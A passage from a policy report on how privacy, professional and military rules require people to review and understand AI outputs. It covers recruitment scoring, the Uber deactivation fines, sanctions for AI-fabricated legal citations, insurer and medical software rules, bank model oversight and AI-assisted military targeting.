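| *SCHUFA* ruling | No test of the person; what matters is how strongly the recipient draws on the score | Not mentioned |
| UK GDPR Article 22A | "Meaningful human involvement" | Not mentioned |
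| ICO draft guidance | Take an active part before the decision applies to anyone | Logic, outputs, limitations and risks |
| California | Review the output with other relevant information; authority to change the decision | How to interpret and use the output |
| Colorado, for review after a refusal | Authority, training and primary evidence; no defaulting to the output | Access to information on use, limitations, data and main factors |

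California's requirement has the clearest legal effect, since an employer can fall under the rules just because its reviewer doesn't understand the output, but it is fairly narrow. A recruiter might know what a score of 87 measures but not that the tool marks down people who answer in their second language. It is arguable whether that recruiter knows how to "use" the output. The ICO's draft covers this gap by naming limitations and risks, but it is only guidance on a statute that doesn't mention understanding.

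### Real decisions for some candidates only

In March 2026 the ICO reported on how employers use automated recruitment tools. Most of the employers believed the tools only supported decisions, because hiring managers looked at the scores on a dashboard and selected candidates by hand. The ICO concluded that in practice the employers were using the tools to make solely automated decisions. It frequently saw evidence suggesting that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. The employers could not consistently show how they prevented managers from relying too heavily on the scores when many people applied.

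In one ICO case study, the same process produces some decisions that count as solely automated and some that don't. A tool marks each candidate red, amber or green and gives the manager a copy of the candidate's answers. The manager is trained to review all the scores, but in practice focuses on the green candidates, reviews some of the amber ones and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, even though a trained manager with access to every answer clicked on each of them.

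Suppose 200 people apply, and the tool marks 40 green, 60 amber and 100 red. The manager weighs the answers of all 40 green candidates and 20 of the amber ones, then rejects everyone else based on their colour rating. Under the ICO's reasoning, the 100 red rejections are automated, and presumably the 40 amber ones are too. That makes 140 of the 200 decisions automated, but an inspector who looked only at the training record and the clicks would find the same human involvement in all 200.

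An employer therefore cannot classify the process as a whole and has to assess human involvement for each candidate. Candidates the tool underrates are the least likely to get a person's attention. If the tool misreads a strong candidate's answers and marks her red, the manager will probably never see them. The ICO also rejects the argument that a process has human involvement because specialists designed the model and recruiters chose its weights. They did this before anyone applied, so they could not influence the outcome for a particular candidate.

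The ICO contrasts this with a recruiter who reviews all the scores, profiles and answers, can also consult CVs, and then decides about each candidate. It accepts this as meaningful involvement. But the ICO does not say whether this recruiter knows how reliable the ranking is, although the draft guidance requires an understanding of limitations. A recruiter could read everything and still let a poor score influence how they judge the rest of the material.

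The ICO lets employers either give every candidate meaningful human involvement or accept that the decisions are automated and apply the safeguards. Employers can fairly object that they bought the tool to avoid reading every application, and the ICO acknowledges that such tools exist to reduce human labour. For a large employer, the second option may well take less staff time and be more honest. If it rejects 1,000 people and 30 ask for human review, spending ten minutes on each request takes five hours, compared with about 167 hours for reviewing every rejected applicant. The other 970 would still depend on the automated decision, including any who did not understand that they could object.

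Official figures for automated decision-making may be low partly because of how organisations describe their tools. The ICO's impact assessment cites a government survey in which only 1 per cent of UK businesses handling digital personal data reported automated decision-making in 2024. The ICO notes that many organisations classify their tools as "decision support" instead, and infers that the true figure is low because many systems retain some human involvement. But the recruitment report found employers using the "decision support" label for decisions that a machine was making.

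### Uber, with and without reviewers

The largest penalty so far for automated decisions under Article 22 was for a more obvious failure. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber 824,990,000 euros, according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by CNIL, the French authority that worked with the Dutch on the case. Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts temporarily when it suspected fraud, and sometimes permanently when their customer ratings were low. The Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions. Drivers whose accounts Uber blocked could no longer earn money through the platform.

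Uber disputes the fine and plans to appeal, according to Sterling's Reuters report, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The case covers events from 2018 to 2022, and the regulator calculated the fine as a fraction of Uber's 2025 turnover. Uber says that its policies include human review, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that it never automated permanent deactivations. It also calls the fine disproportionate, partly because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

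If the authority is right about the facts, the case is legally simple. Companies can learn from it that having no reviewer is a legal risk, but it gives them little help in judging whether an existing reviewer does enough. A company could respond by adding someone who approves every deactivation within seconds.

In a case against Uber, several drivers had lost their accounts over alleged fraud, and Uber said a team of employees had reviewed such cases. A district court in Amsterdam accepted this as human involvement in 2021. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed that finding in April 2023 because Uber had not shown that its employees' part in the decisions was much more than symbolic. Under that ruling, a company that relies on human involvement has to prove what its employees contributed.

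### What evidence would a regulator look for?

The Spanish and Dutch guidance suggests that such proof might start with the reviewer's power over the outcome. The Spanish authority gives the example of a prison officer who handles a parole application that includes an algorithm's prediction of reoffending. The officer takes part in the procedure but can change neither the prediction nor the judge's decision, so the officer's involvement does not count. The Dutch text describes a manager who receives an automated warning about an underperforming employee and sees at once that it concerns the wrong person, but nobody has ever shown the manager how to correct the system. This manager would have authority on an organisation chart but could not exercise it if a regulator asked for a demonstration.

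Evidence of competence should go beyond a certificate. To test whether training has worked, the Dutch authority suggests asking whether the reviewer knows which inputs matter most, how changing them affects the output, and how often the algorithm is wrong. It also suggests asking whether the reviewer can recognise when an output is likely to be wrong, and whether they could make the decision without the algorithm. The benefits officer might pass only the last of these tests, because she knows benefit claims well but misreads the 87.

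Few people can master both a specialist field and an algorithm. The Dutch authority accepts that in medicine, for example, those who decide about patients may need to work in a team with colleagues who can evaluate the system. This is a sensible concession, provided the team members talk to each other before the decision. Otherwise, a hospital may employ a data scientist with the required knowledge without that knowledge informing the decision.

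Independence is harder to document because pressure to agree rarely appears in a written policy. The Spanish authority looks for limits on how many outputs a reviewer may dispute, disadvantages for reviewers who dispute them, and reluctance to question a system the organisation has invested in. The Dutch authority gives the hypothetical example of an intermediary that handles claims for insurers and tells its reviewers not to decide in favour of policyholders too often. Even if these reviewers understand the algorithm and have the right to overrule it, that instruction means they are not independent.

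Pressure can also come from the output itself. Suppose an experienced recruiter interviews a candidate and doubts their leadership, but an algorithm has given the candidate a 9 for leadership based on a cover letter. The Dutch authority observes that the recruiter's judgement is harder to explain than a number, so the recruiter may give way. An employer that demands precise reasons for overruling the tool could make this worse, since experienced people cannot always put their reasons into words. But an interviewer's vague doubts may be prejudice, and the authority warns that people can have biases an algorithm lacks. An employer could reasonably ask the recruiter what the doubts are based on, and ask the tool's provider the same about the score.

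Time is the easiest requirement to check. The Spanish authority describes a worker who must oversee decisions on 100 reports a day, each 100 pages long. In an eight-hour day, that is about 21 pages a minute, faster than anyone can read. A regulator can tell from the workload and the length of the files alone that this review cannot be real. Neither the Spanish nor the Dutch authority sets a minimum time per decision, and the Dutch authority explains that the right amount depends on the context.

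Missing evidence of meaningful human involvement can be a problem in itself. The Dutch tax authority, the Belastingdienst, reports in a policy response that the data protection authority raised a concern about the tax authority's use of automated tools to select cases. The concern was that human intervention after the selection was not always meaningful, or that the tax authority had not yet been able to show that it was. An organisation with excellent reviewers could face the same criticism if it kept no records of their work.

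The Dutch authority suggests tracking how often reviewers reject outputs and occasionally planting a wrong one to see whether they notice. It treats the rejection rate only as a starting point for investigation, and warns that monitoring can discourage disagreement. Poland's employment offices recorded every change advisers made to job seekers' profiles. A trainer told staff that the ministry would check the changes and ask for explanations, and advisers seldom corrected the algorithm after that.

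## What must professionals and officials check before acting on an AI output?

The test in privacy law is whether a person took a real part in a decision. The rules for lawyers, doctors, insurers, banks, civil servants and police officers also specify what somebody has to check. Some require a check of the output itself against a source outside the AI system, such as a law report or a patient's records. Others require that the operator can see the data and reasoning behind the output. Still others require somebody to know the system's limits, such as how often it is wrong and for whom.

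A professional can meet one of these duties without meeting another. A lawyer who looks up and reads every case cited in a chatbot's draft has checked the output, even if she doesn't know how the chatbot works. A loan officer may know that a credit model does badly with self-employed applicants and still be unable to tell why it rejected a particular one. A doctor may know that a program recommended a drug because of a guideline and a blood test without knowing that the blood came from another patient.

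### Checking the output itself

Lawyers have the clearest duty to check AI outputs. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (July 2024), on text-generating AI, bases this duty on the ordinary duty of competence. The opinion is advice on model rules, which each state adapts into binding ones. How much checking is needed depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who uses a tool to summarise a large set of contracts need not reread them all if she has already checked the tool's summaries of a smaller set against the contracts and found them accurate.

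Checking a sample of contract summaries works if the other contracts resemble those in the sample, but a court filing requires checking every citation, because each one has to be real. The opinion requires lawyers to review the tool's analysis as well as its citations, and to correct misstatements of law and fact, before filing.

In the leading English case, Frederick Ayinde sued the London Borough of Haringey over temporary housing, and his written case cited five court decisions that did not exist. According to New Law Journal's *Judge highlights perils of fake cases* (2025), his solicitors called these "minor citation errors". The judge could not establish that AI had invented the cases, but he referred the legal team to their regulators and ordered them to pay wasted costs, which compensate the other side for unnecessary expense.

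A higher-ranking panel then used the case, *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey*, to state the duty for the whole profession (Sharp and Johnson, 2025). It held that lawyers who research with AI must check the results against authoritative sources, such as the National Archives' database of judgments, before advising a client or addressing a court. The duty also applies to lawyers who rely on somebody else's AI research, just as it applies to those who rely on a trainee's work.

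New Law Journal (2025) reported that the panel did not start contempt proceedings against the barrister or a solicitor in a second case. Negligence is not enough for contempt; the lawyer must know that the material is false or lack an honest belief that it is true. But Sharp and Johnson warned that a public rebuke will rarely be enough in future. They also told the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers to make sure everyone understands and follows these duties, and said that courts would ask whether they had.

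In the trademark case *Flycatcher*, a federal judge in New York found that 14 of the 60 cases cited in a lawyer's brief did not exist. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) describes how he put the brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. He cited invented cases in two more filings, the second after the judge had warned him. In February 2026 she entered a default judgment, so his client lost without a ruling on the merits. In October she ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 to the opposing attorney who had uncovered the false citations.

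It was enough for the judge that he was aware of a high probability that his method would produce false citations and went ahead anyway. She did not need proof that he knew the cases were fake. His knowledge of AI counted against him because he had not acted on it. She added that even if his account were true, he would have broken the rules by "submitting cases without reading them".

The best-known count of such cases comes from Damien Charlotin, a French legal researcher who keeps a database of court decisions about AI-generated falsehoods in filings. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that he had found 2,334 cases worldwide by 23 November 2026. The number of new cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations* (Lee,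 2026) counts 76 confirmed or suspected cases in the UK by early September.

Charlotin largely credits better AI tools for the decline, and he does not think there are many cases "all things considered". But his database includes only errors that a court noticed and wrote about, so the true number must be higher. Some of the decline may also be due to errors becoming harder to notice. Garner points out in *Bryan Garner on Words* that a wholly invented case is easy to catch. In an analysis of 3,609 errors reported in Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026), 53 per cent were invented citations, 26 per cent misdescribed real cases and 20 per cent were false quotations. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) reports a US appeals court's remark in February that the problem is now often false quotations or statements of law.

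Ayinde's written case also contained this subtler kind of error. It stated that section 188(3) of the Housing Act "requires" a council to house someone who is waiting for a review, but the Act provides only that the council "may" do so. Checking only that the section exists would not have revealed the mistake.

Training does not replace checking the output. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a US law firm that had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. The chair of its AI subcommittee still filed a document with quotations that did not appear in the cases he cited. When he learned of this, he submitted a correction that removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate descriptions in place. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 himself and did not sanction the firm.

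Specialised research tools need checking too, even though they look up real documents before answering. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, which found that such tools gave false or misleading answers 17 to 33 per cent of the time. Newer tools probably do better. The library also mentions a new rule in one US state under which filings must include a verification that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited". A lawyer could sign this without checking, but the signature would make it harder to plead ignorance later.

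Several US states now require health insurers to have a clinician check the patient's case, after reports that insurers had denied claims in bulk. California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, allows only a physician or another qualified health professional to deny, delay or change care on the ground that it isn't medically necessary. That person must consider the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. Since July 2026, Arizona has required an insurer's medical director to review such denials individually, using independent medical judgement.

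Neither law requires the doctor to know how the insurer's software reached its recommendation. That is defensible, because a cardiologist who has read the file can decide whether a patient needs surgery without knowing how the software works. The laws also let insurers approve care automatically. A wrong approval costs the insurer money but doesn't deprive the patient of treatment, as a wrong denial can.

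Texas goes further and prohibits insurers' reviewers from using an automated system to make a denial "wholly or partly". The limits of "partly" are unclear. If software approves 900 of 1,000 requests and sends the other 100 to a doctor who knows it didn't approve them, the doctor may start out inclined to refuse, but the insurer would argue that the software had denied nothing.

Police officers face a similar problem when they look for evidence to support a face-recognition match. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. Software had matched a poor security-camera image to his old driving licence photo, and a security contractor had then picked him out of a photo line-up. Her choice looked like a second piece of evidence, but she had seen only the footage of the theft, so she was repeating the software's comparison.

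Williams sued, and the 2024 settlement binds the Detroit police to rules that a federal court can enforce for four years. Officers may not arrest anyone based on a match alone, or on a match followed directly by a photo line-up. Before holding a line-up, they need independent and reliable evidence that links the person to the crime. Phone records that place a suspect near the shop might qualify.

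The Detroit rule may protect people better than the EU AI Act's requirement that two people confirm a biometric match. The software searches for faces that look alike, so the same resemblance can fool two careful officers. Phone records don't depend on appearance. Under the Detroit rule, however, the police will sometimes have to drop a correct match because they find nothing to support it.

### Seeing the basis for the output

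A doctor often can't look up whether a program's recommendation is correct. For example, no database lists the right treatment for a particular patient with kidney failure. US law instead gives software makers a reason to show the doctor what the recommendation is based on.

Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that advises clinicians does not count as a medical device. Its maker then avoids device regulation by the FDA, the US agency responsible for medicines and medical devices. The agency revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. To qualify, the software must

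- not acquire, process or analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces
- work with medical information, such as test results and clinical guidelines
- support a health professional's judgement without replacing or directing it
- enable the professional to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, and so not rely primarily on them.

Software that fails any of these tests remains a device, which the FDA can regulate, but failing does not make it illegal. A program that finds tumours on scans is always a device, however good its explanations are.

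For the last test, the FDA recommends telling clinicians which patients the software is for, what information it needs, how its makers developed it, what data they used and how well it performed in clinical studies. The software should also point out gaps in the individual patient's data, such as a missing test result. For the kidney patient, the program might show which laboratory values it used and which passage of a treatment guideline they matched. A doctor could then notice that the guideline does not cover a patient who is also pregnant.

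This works best for software that applies written guidelines. If the program is a statistical model trained on 200,000 patients, there may be no passage to read. The FDA accepts machine learning in principle and asks for a plain-language summary of the method, the data and the test results. From this summary, the doctor can learn how well the program performs in general, and so what its limits are, but she may not learn why it chose this treatment for this patient. The FDA says in its guidance that seeing how the logic applied to the patient will help, but it doesn't say how much of that logic a doctor can see when the model is complex.

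The FDA also excludes software for urgent decisions from the exemption, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its output. The agency also reasons that automation bias increases when people must act fast. A program that estimates a patient's long-term risk of heart trouble may qualify for the exemption, but one that predicts a heart attack within 24 hours remains a device. The 2022 version put this limit in the test about supporting a professional's judgement. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA has moved it to the test about independent review, without defining when a decision is time-critical.

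The limit fits better there, since review takes time. But it concerns the urgency of the medical decision, not the doctor's workload. A program that recommends cholesterol drugs can qualify because the decision is not an emergency, even at a clinic where doctors have eight minutes per patient and never open the explanation.

The FDA has relaxed its position on software that recommends a single option. Its 2022 guidance associated automation bias with single answers rather than lists, according to Mondaq's *Developers Take Note FDA Issues Clinical Decision Support Software Final Guidance*. The agency no longer intends to enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software passes the other tests. Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* lists this among the main changes.

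There is a good argument for showing a doctor only one option when only one is appropriate. If one antibiotic suits a patient and four do not, listing all five doesn't give the doctor a real choice. However, the software's maker will first decide that only one option is appropriate. A doctor who sees one drug on the screen has less reason to wonder about the others, which matters most if the maker was wrong to leave them out.

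The exemption depends on what the software is *intended* to enable. Like the AI Act's duty to "enable" oversight, it does not require a doctor to read the explanation. In nonbinding guidance, the FDA says some developers may need to test whether users can follow the explanation, but developers may use other approaches.

Generative AI will make the basis for an output harder to show, although sometimes a doctor won't need it. In August, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes two such programs, which draft reports on chest X-rays for a radiologist to review. The FDA has granted them a status that is meant to speed up development and review but is not an approval. A radiologist can check the draft against the X-ray, which would probably catch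 more errors than reading an explanation of how the program writes.

### Knowing the system's limits

Some faults show up only across many cases. If a credit model overestimates how reliably self-employed people repay, no single application will reveal it. US bank regulators therefore rely on specialists who examine the model itself. Their 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, made "effective challenge" its guiding principle. The Federal Reserve defined this as critical analysis by objective, informed parties who can identify a model's limitations and "produce appropriate changes".

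FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024), another regulator's version of the same text, explains why effective challenge takes competence, incentives and influence. An analyst needs technical skill to find a fault in a credit model. She is more likely to report it if she did not build the model and her pay does not depend on defending it. The bank may keep using the model despite her report unless she has authority or support from senior managers.

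People who use a model every day are less dependable critics because, as the FDIC observes, they are less likely to challenge results that benefit them. A sales manager who earns a bonus for every new loan will complain when the model rejects good customers, but probably not when it accepts bad ones. The guidance therefore advised banks to also seek criticism from outside the business line.

Under this arrangement, people other than the operator hold most of the knowledge. The 2011 text did state that decision makers need to understand a model's limitations so that they do not use it for purposes it was not designed for. But the analysts' findings help a loan officer only if somebody passes them on to her.

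In April 2026 the regulators replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance keeps effective challenge and now describes it as the work of people with expertise, independence and standing in the organisation. It says effective use of a model "depends on a clear understanding of a model's limitations". The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It does not cover generative AI or agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence, because these are "novel and rapidly evolving".

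Banks that ignore the new guidance will face no supervisory criticism for that alone. Regulators can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. They also withdrew several related documents, including 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

A lighter approach suits a bank with a few simple models, which gains little from the procedures of a global investment bank. The revised text is also right that the quality of a review matters more than where the reviewers sit on the organisation chart. But an analyst who wants to stop a profitable model has probably lost some influence, because she can no longer warn her managers that examiners will criticise them for departing from the guidance. Leaving out generative AI is harder to defend, because a bank that uses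 a language model to summarise loan applications must work out its own controls for a system whose errors are less predictable than those of an ordinary credit score.

The US government's rules for its own agencies deal more directly with the people who operate AI systems. Memorandum M-25-21, which the Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025, covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must give operators of these systems enough training, assessment and oversight to interpret the output, act on it and manage the risks. They must also test the system before use, monitor it, and provide suitable human oversight where practicable. Agencies had a year to comply or stop using the system, although an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing.

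The memorandum would cover the benefits agency's fraud score if the agency were American and the score were a principal basis for stopping payments. The agency might argue that the officer's judgement was the real basis and the score only one factor, but that would be hard to believe when the officer has two minutes per file.

Canada's 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making bases federal departments' duties on a system's likely impact. A department completes a questionnaire that places the system on one of four levels. At level two, the department must have documentation on the system's design and functions. At level three, employees must also complete training courses. At level four, they must repeat the courses, and the department must be able to verify that they did. A person must make the final decision at levels three and four.

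The Canadian rules are easier to audit because an inspector can check within minutes whether someone finished a course, though completion proves little more than attendance. The American memorandum mentions assessing operators, which could mean testing whether they can interpret the output, but it does not prescribe a test, so an agency could settle for a five-question quiz about AI in general.

Formal Opinion 512 also includes such a duty. Lawyers need not become experts, but they must have a reasonable understanding of the capabilities and limitations of the particular tool they use, and may draw on other people's expertise to get it. Checking citations is not enough to protect clients, because a lawyer who doesn't realise that the tool stores what she types might verify every case in a draft and still disclose a client's secrets.

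### Which duties are enforced?

These rules differ in who could notice a breach and in what would follow.

| Duty | Who could notice a breach | Likely consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers must verify citations | The opponent, the judge or anyone else with a legal database | Costs, fines, referral to a regulator, sometimes loss of the case |
| A clinician must decide on insurance denials (California, Arizona) | The state regulator, or a patient who obtains the file | Action by the regulator |
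| Detroit police need evidence beyond a face match | Defence lawyers and courts | Court enforcement until 2028 |
| Exempt medical software must let clinicians review its basis | The FDA, from the software and its labelling | Regulation as a medical device |
| Banks should subject models to effective challenge | Bank supervisors | None for departing from the guidance alone |
| US agencies must train operators of high-impact AI | Mainly the agency itself | The agency must stop using the system, unless it grants a waiver |
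| Canadian departments must train employees | The department and the Treasury Board | Internal measures |

Courts enforce the duty to verify citations more visibly than other duties to check AI outputs, mainly because false citations are easy to catch rather than because of how much harm they cause. An opponent receives a copy of the filing, has every reason to look for mistakes and can look up a case in a minute. If the case can't be found, no expert needs to explain why that matters. After *Flycatcher*, the opponent may also be paid for the search. Penalties vary widely: Legal Reader reports more than $1.15 million in recorded fines and similar payments, and says similar errors have led to anything from a warning to a suspension.

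A misunderstood risk score has none of these features. Suppose a loan officer rejects the baker because he misreads a credit score, much as the benefits officer misreads her 87. He records "insufficient creditworthiness", as he would have if he had understood the score and found other problems. The baker sees neither the score nor the officer's reasoning. To discover the mistake, somebody would have to ask the officer what the score means, or compare his decisions with those of colleagues who know.

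The *Flycatcher* judge faced a similar question about what a lawyer had understood, but the missing cases were enough proof for her to decide the case without fully answering it. If a regulator accuses the bank of failing to train its loan officer, the bank can produce a certificate, and the regulator has no comparable evidence to counter it.

Organisations will probably focus on preventing errors that others can catch. Law firms can already buy or build software that looks up citations, and *AI Hallucination Cases* offers a checker that Charlotin developed from his database. Such tools should make invented cases rarer still. They are less certain to help when a chatbot misdescribes a real case, because a lawyer may have to read and understand the whole decision to see that it does not support the argument.

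## What must soldiers understand before using AI to select targets?

The law of armed conflict required soldiers to check their targets long before AI. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, requires anyone who plans or decides on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one, such as an enemy fighter or an arms depot, and not a civilian or a school. They must not attack if they expect the harm to civilians to be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage, a rule lawyers call *proportionality*. If it becomes apparent that the target is not military, they must cancel the attack.

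The treaty binds more than 170 states. The United States and Israel have not joined it, but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, regards these duties as customary law, which binds every state. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, so a staff that spends three days preparing a strike must check more than a gunner under fire must.

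Article 57 is hard for soldiers to obey without knowing something about the software they use, even though the article does not mention software. Suppose a program marks a man as a fighter because his phone often contacts the phones of known fighters. An intelligence analyst opens his call records, finds the same contacts and confirms the target. She has only repeated the program's comparison, as the witness in the Detroit face-recognition case did. If she had known that the program relied on call records, she could have looked for a different kind of evidence, such as footage of him at a weapons store.

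She also needs to know how often the program is wrong. The treaty tells attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, and an analyst who has no idea of the error rate can't tell how much doubt she should have. The error rate matters for proportionality too. Say that planners expect each strike on a house to kill one fighter and four relatives, and that one identification in ten is wrong. Ten strikes would then kill nine fighters and 41 civilians, rather than ten and 40. The totals barely change, but one family of five dies for no military advantage at all. (Whether even the correct strikes would be proportionate is a separate question.)

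A basic understanding of the program is enough, provided the analyst knows what evidence the program uses and how reliable the program is in this war and this place. The analyst does not need to understand its code.

### Weapons that choose targets and software that recommends them

The main US policy on the subject is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. An example would be a drone that flies to an area, recognises a tank and attacks it without an operator's approval.

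A *decision-support system* gives information or recommendations to a person, who decides what to do. The analyst's program is one. If she approves its recommendation, a pilot may attack with a bomb that contains no AI. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* on military AI explains that the law of armed conflict applies to all means and methods of warfare, so it covers both weapons that contain AI and decision-support systems. But many of the newer rules apply only to weapons, while much of the reported use of AI in targeting involves decision-support systems.

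Directive 3000.09 excludes systems "that are not weapon systems", but it covers semi-autonomous weapons, including those that point out possible targets to an operator or rank the ones already selected. It therefore covers target-recognition software built into a drone's controls. It probably does not cover a program on a headquarters server that ranks 500 people for analysts, if the Pentagon treats that program as intelligence software. The directive also uses "operator" to mean someone who operates a platform or a weapon, which excludes the analyst.

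*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, discusses treating the software "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system in its own right. That would close much of the gap, but it would also bring much ordinary intelligence software under procedures meant for missiles, which the Pentagon would probably resist.

### What the texts ask people to understand

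For the systems it covers, Directive 3000.09 requires the military services to establish training and doctrine to ensure that operators and commanders "understand the functioning, capabilities, and limitations of a system's autonomy". This understanding must cover realistic conditions, including what an enemy might do to the system. The interface must also be readily understandable to trained operators.

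But the services certify that operators "have been trained", not that they have understood. For some autonomous weapons, senior officials must also verify that operators and commanders use the training before the weapons are fielded. That review does not apply to semi-autonomous weapons or to certain defensive systems, and the deputy secretary can waive it for urgent military need. The directive is a policy that binds the department's own personnel, and the department can rewrite it.

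In June, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to issue an update. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) set a 90-day deadline of 3 September and required annual reviews after that. No reliable public report shows that the Pentagon met the deadline, though it may have issued the update without announcing it. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) had warned the defense secretary that a rapid revision could compress testing or limit commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement over the use of force.

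The same memorandum orders an AI training curriculum to teach national security personnel to use AI systems according to the applicable guidance and to "maintain literacy on the current AI frontier", including its capabilities and limitations. The curriculum covers people who use recommendation software as well as those who fire weapons. But the requirement is general, like the AI literacy duty in the EU AI Act, so the training need not explain why a particular targeting program confuses ambulances with troop carriers.

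The Pentagon's targeting doctrine would be a natural place for a more specific rule, because it covers how the armed forces choose targets whatever software or weapon they use. The Pentagon revised it in April without telling the public. Bloomberg obtained the text, and its report, carried by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, quotes a new chapter that predicts a move from humans initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The chapter acknowledges that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but the doctrine does not supply them. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. That statement is about current practice, so it does not necessarily contradict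 the chapter's prediction.

Outside the United States, the broadest text on training is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the US government launched in 2023. States that endorse it agree that people who use military AI, or approve its use, should have enough training to "sufficiently understand" its capabilities and limitations. The training is meant to help them make judgements that fit the context and to reduce automation bias. Vergun (2023), in *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*, counted 47 endorsing states that November and noted that military AI includes decision-support systems. The declaration would therefore cover both the analyst and the commander who approves her target. But the Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*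 describes it as "non-legally binding guidelines", so endorsing states have no legal duty under it to provide the training.

In 2021, the ICRC adopted the position that states should prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain (ICRC, 2022). If a commander can't predict what a weapon will attack, Directive 3000.09 suggests better training, whereas the ICRC's position implies that nobody should use the weapon. One source of unpredictability is machine learning that lets a weapon's functioning change after activation (ICRC, 2026). Training can't teach soldiers how such a weapon will behave if its makers don't know either.

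The ICRC also wants states to ban autonomous weapons that target people and to restrict the rest. These are proposals for new law, so they do not bind anyone. Some of what the ICRC proposes may already be law, since existing rules prohibit weapons that soldiers cannot reliably direct at a military target.

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with 128 parties. In 2023 their expert group agreed that states should, when necessary, provide "appropriate training and instructions" for operators, but it didn't specify what operators should understand. Later drafts refer to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which implies some understanding without saying what it must include. In September 2026 the states agreed on basic elements of a definition, according to Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?*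 (2026). The ICRC considered the group's draft a strong enough basis to start negotiating a treaty.

The review conference in Geneva did not start those negotiations. Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed them, but the convention works by consensus, so any state can block a decision. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) names the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of binding rules. On 21 November the parties agreed to spend two more years developing an "instrument". The experts will recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief called this a significant achievement, while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had voted for negotiations in October.

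| Text | What people must understand | Does it cover recommendation software? | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol I, Article 57 | Not stated, but the duty to verify implies some knowledge | Yes | Yes, on its parties; on all states as custom, in the ICRC's view |
| Directive 3000.09 | The functioning, capabilities and limitations of the system's autonomy | Only as part of a weapon system | As policy within the Pentagon |
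| Political Declaration | Capabilities and limitations, well enough to judge in context | Yes | No |
| ICRC position | The weapon's effects, or nobody should use it | No | No |
| UN expert group, 2023 | Not stated; "appropriate training and instructions" | No | No |

The most explicit requirements for what soldiers must understand are thus either policies that one government can change or promises that no court enforces. Under the binding law, commanders have to work out for themselves what they need to know. Even if the Geneva talks produce a treaty in 2028, it might not help the analyst, because the talks concern weapons that select and engage targets on their own.

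### Lavender

The best-known account of recommendation software in war is a report by the journalist Yuval Abraham on Israel's campaign in Gaza, published in April 2024 in +972 Magazine and Local Call. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him that a system called Lavender scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad, and at its peak marked as many as 37,000 as suspected militants. Early in the war, the army approved it for wide use after staff checked a sample of several hundred by hand and found that about 90 per cent were correct.

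One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving it, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. Hamas's armed wing had no women, so a woman on the list had to be a mistake. This check could not catch a male civilian marked by mistake. According to the sources, the system sometimes marked police officers, relatives of militants, and people who shared a militant's name or used a militant's old phone.

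The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one. It said the system is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people it may attack, and that its rules require analysts to examine every target independently.

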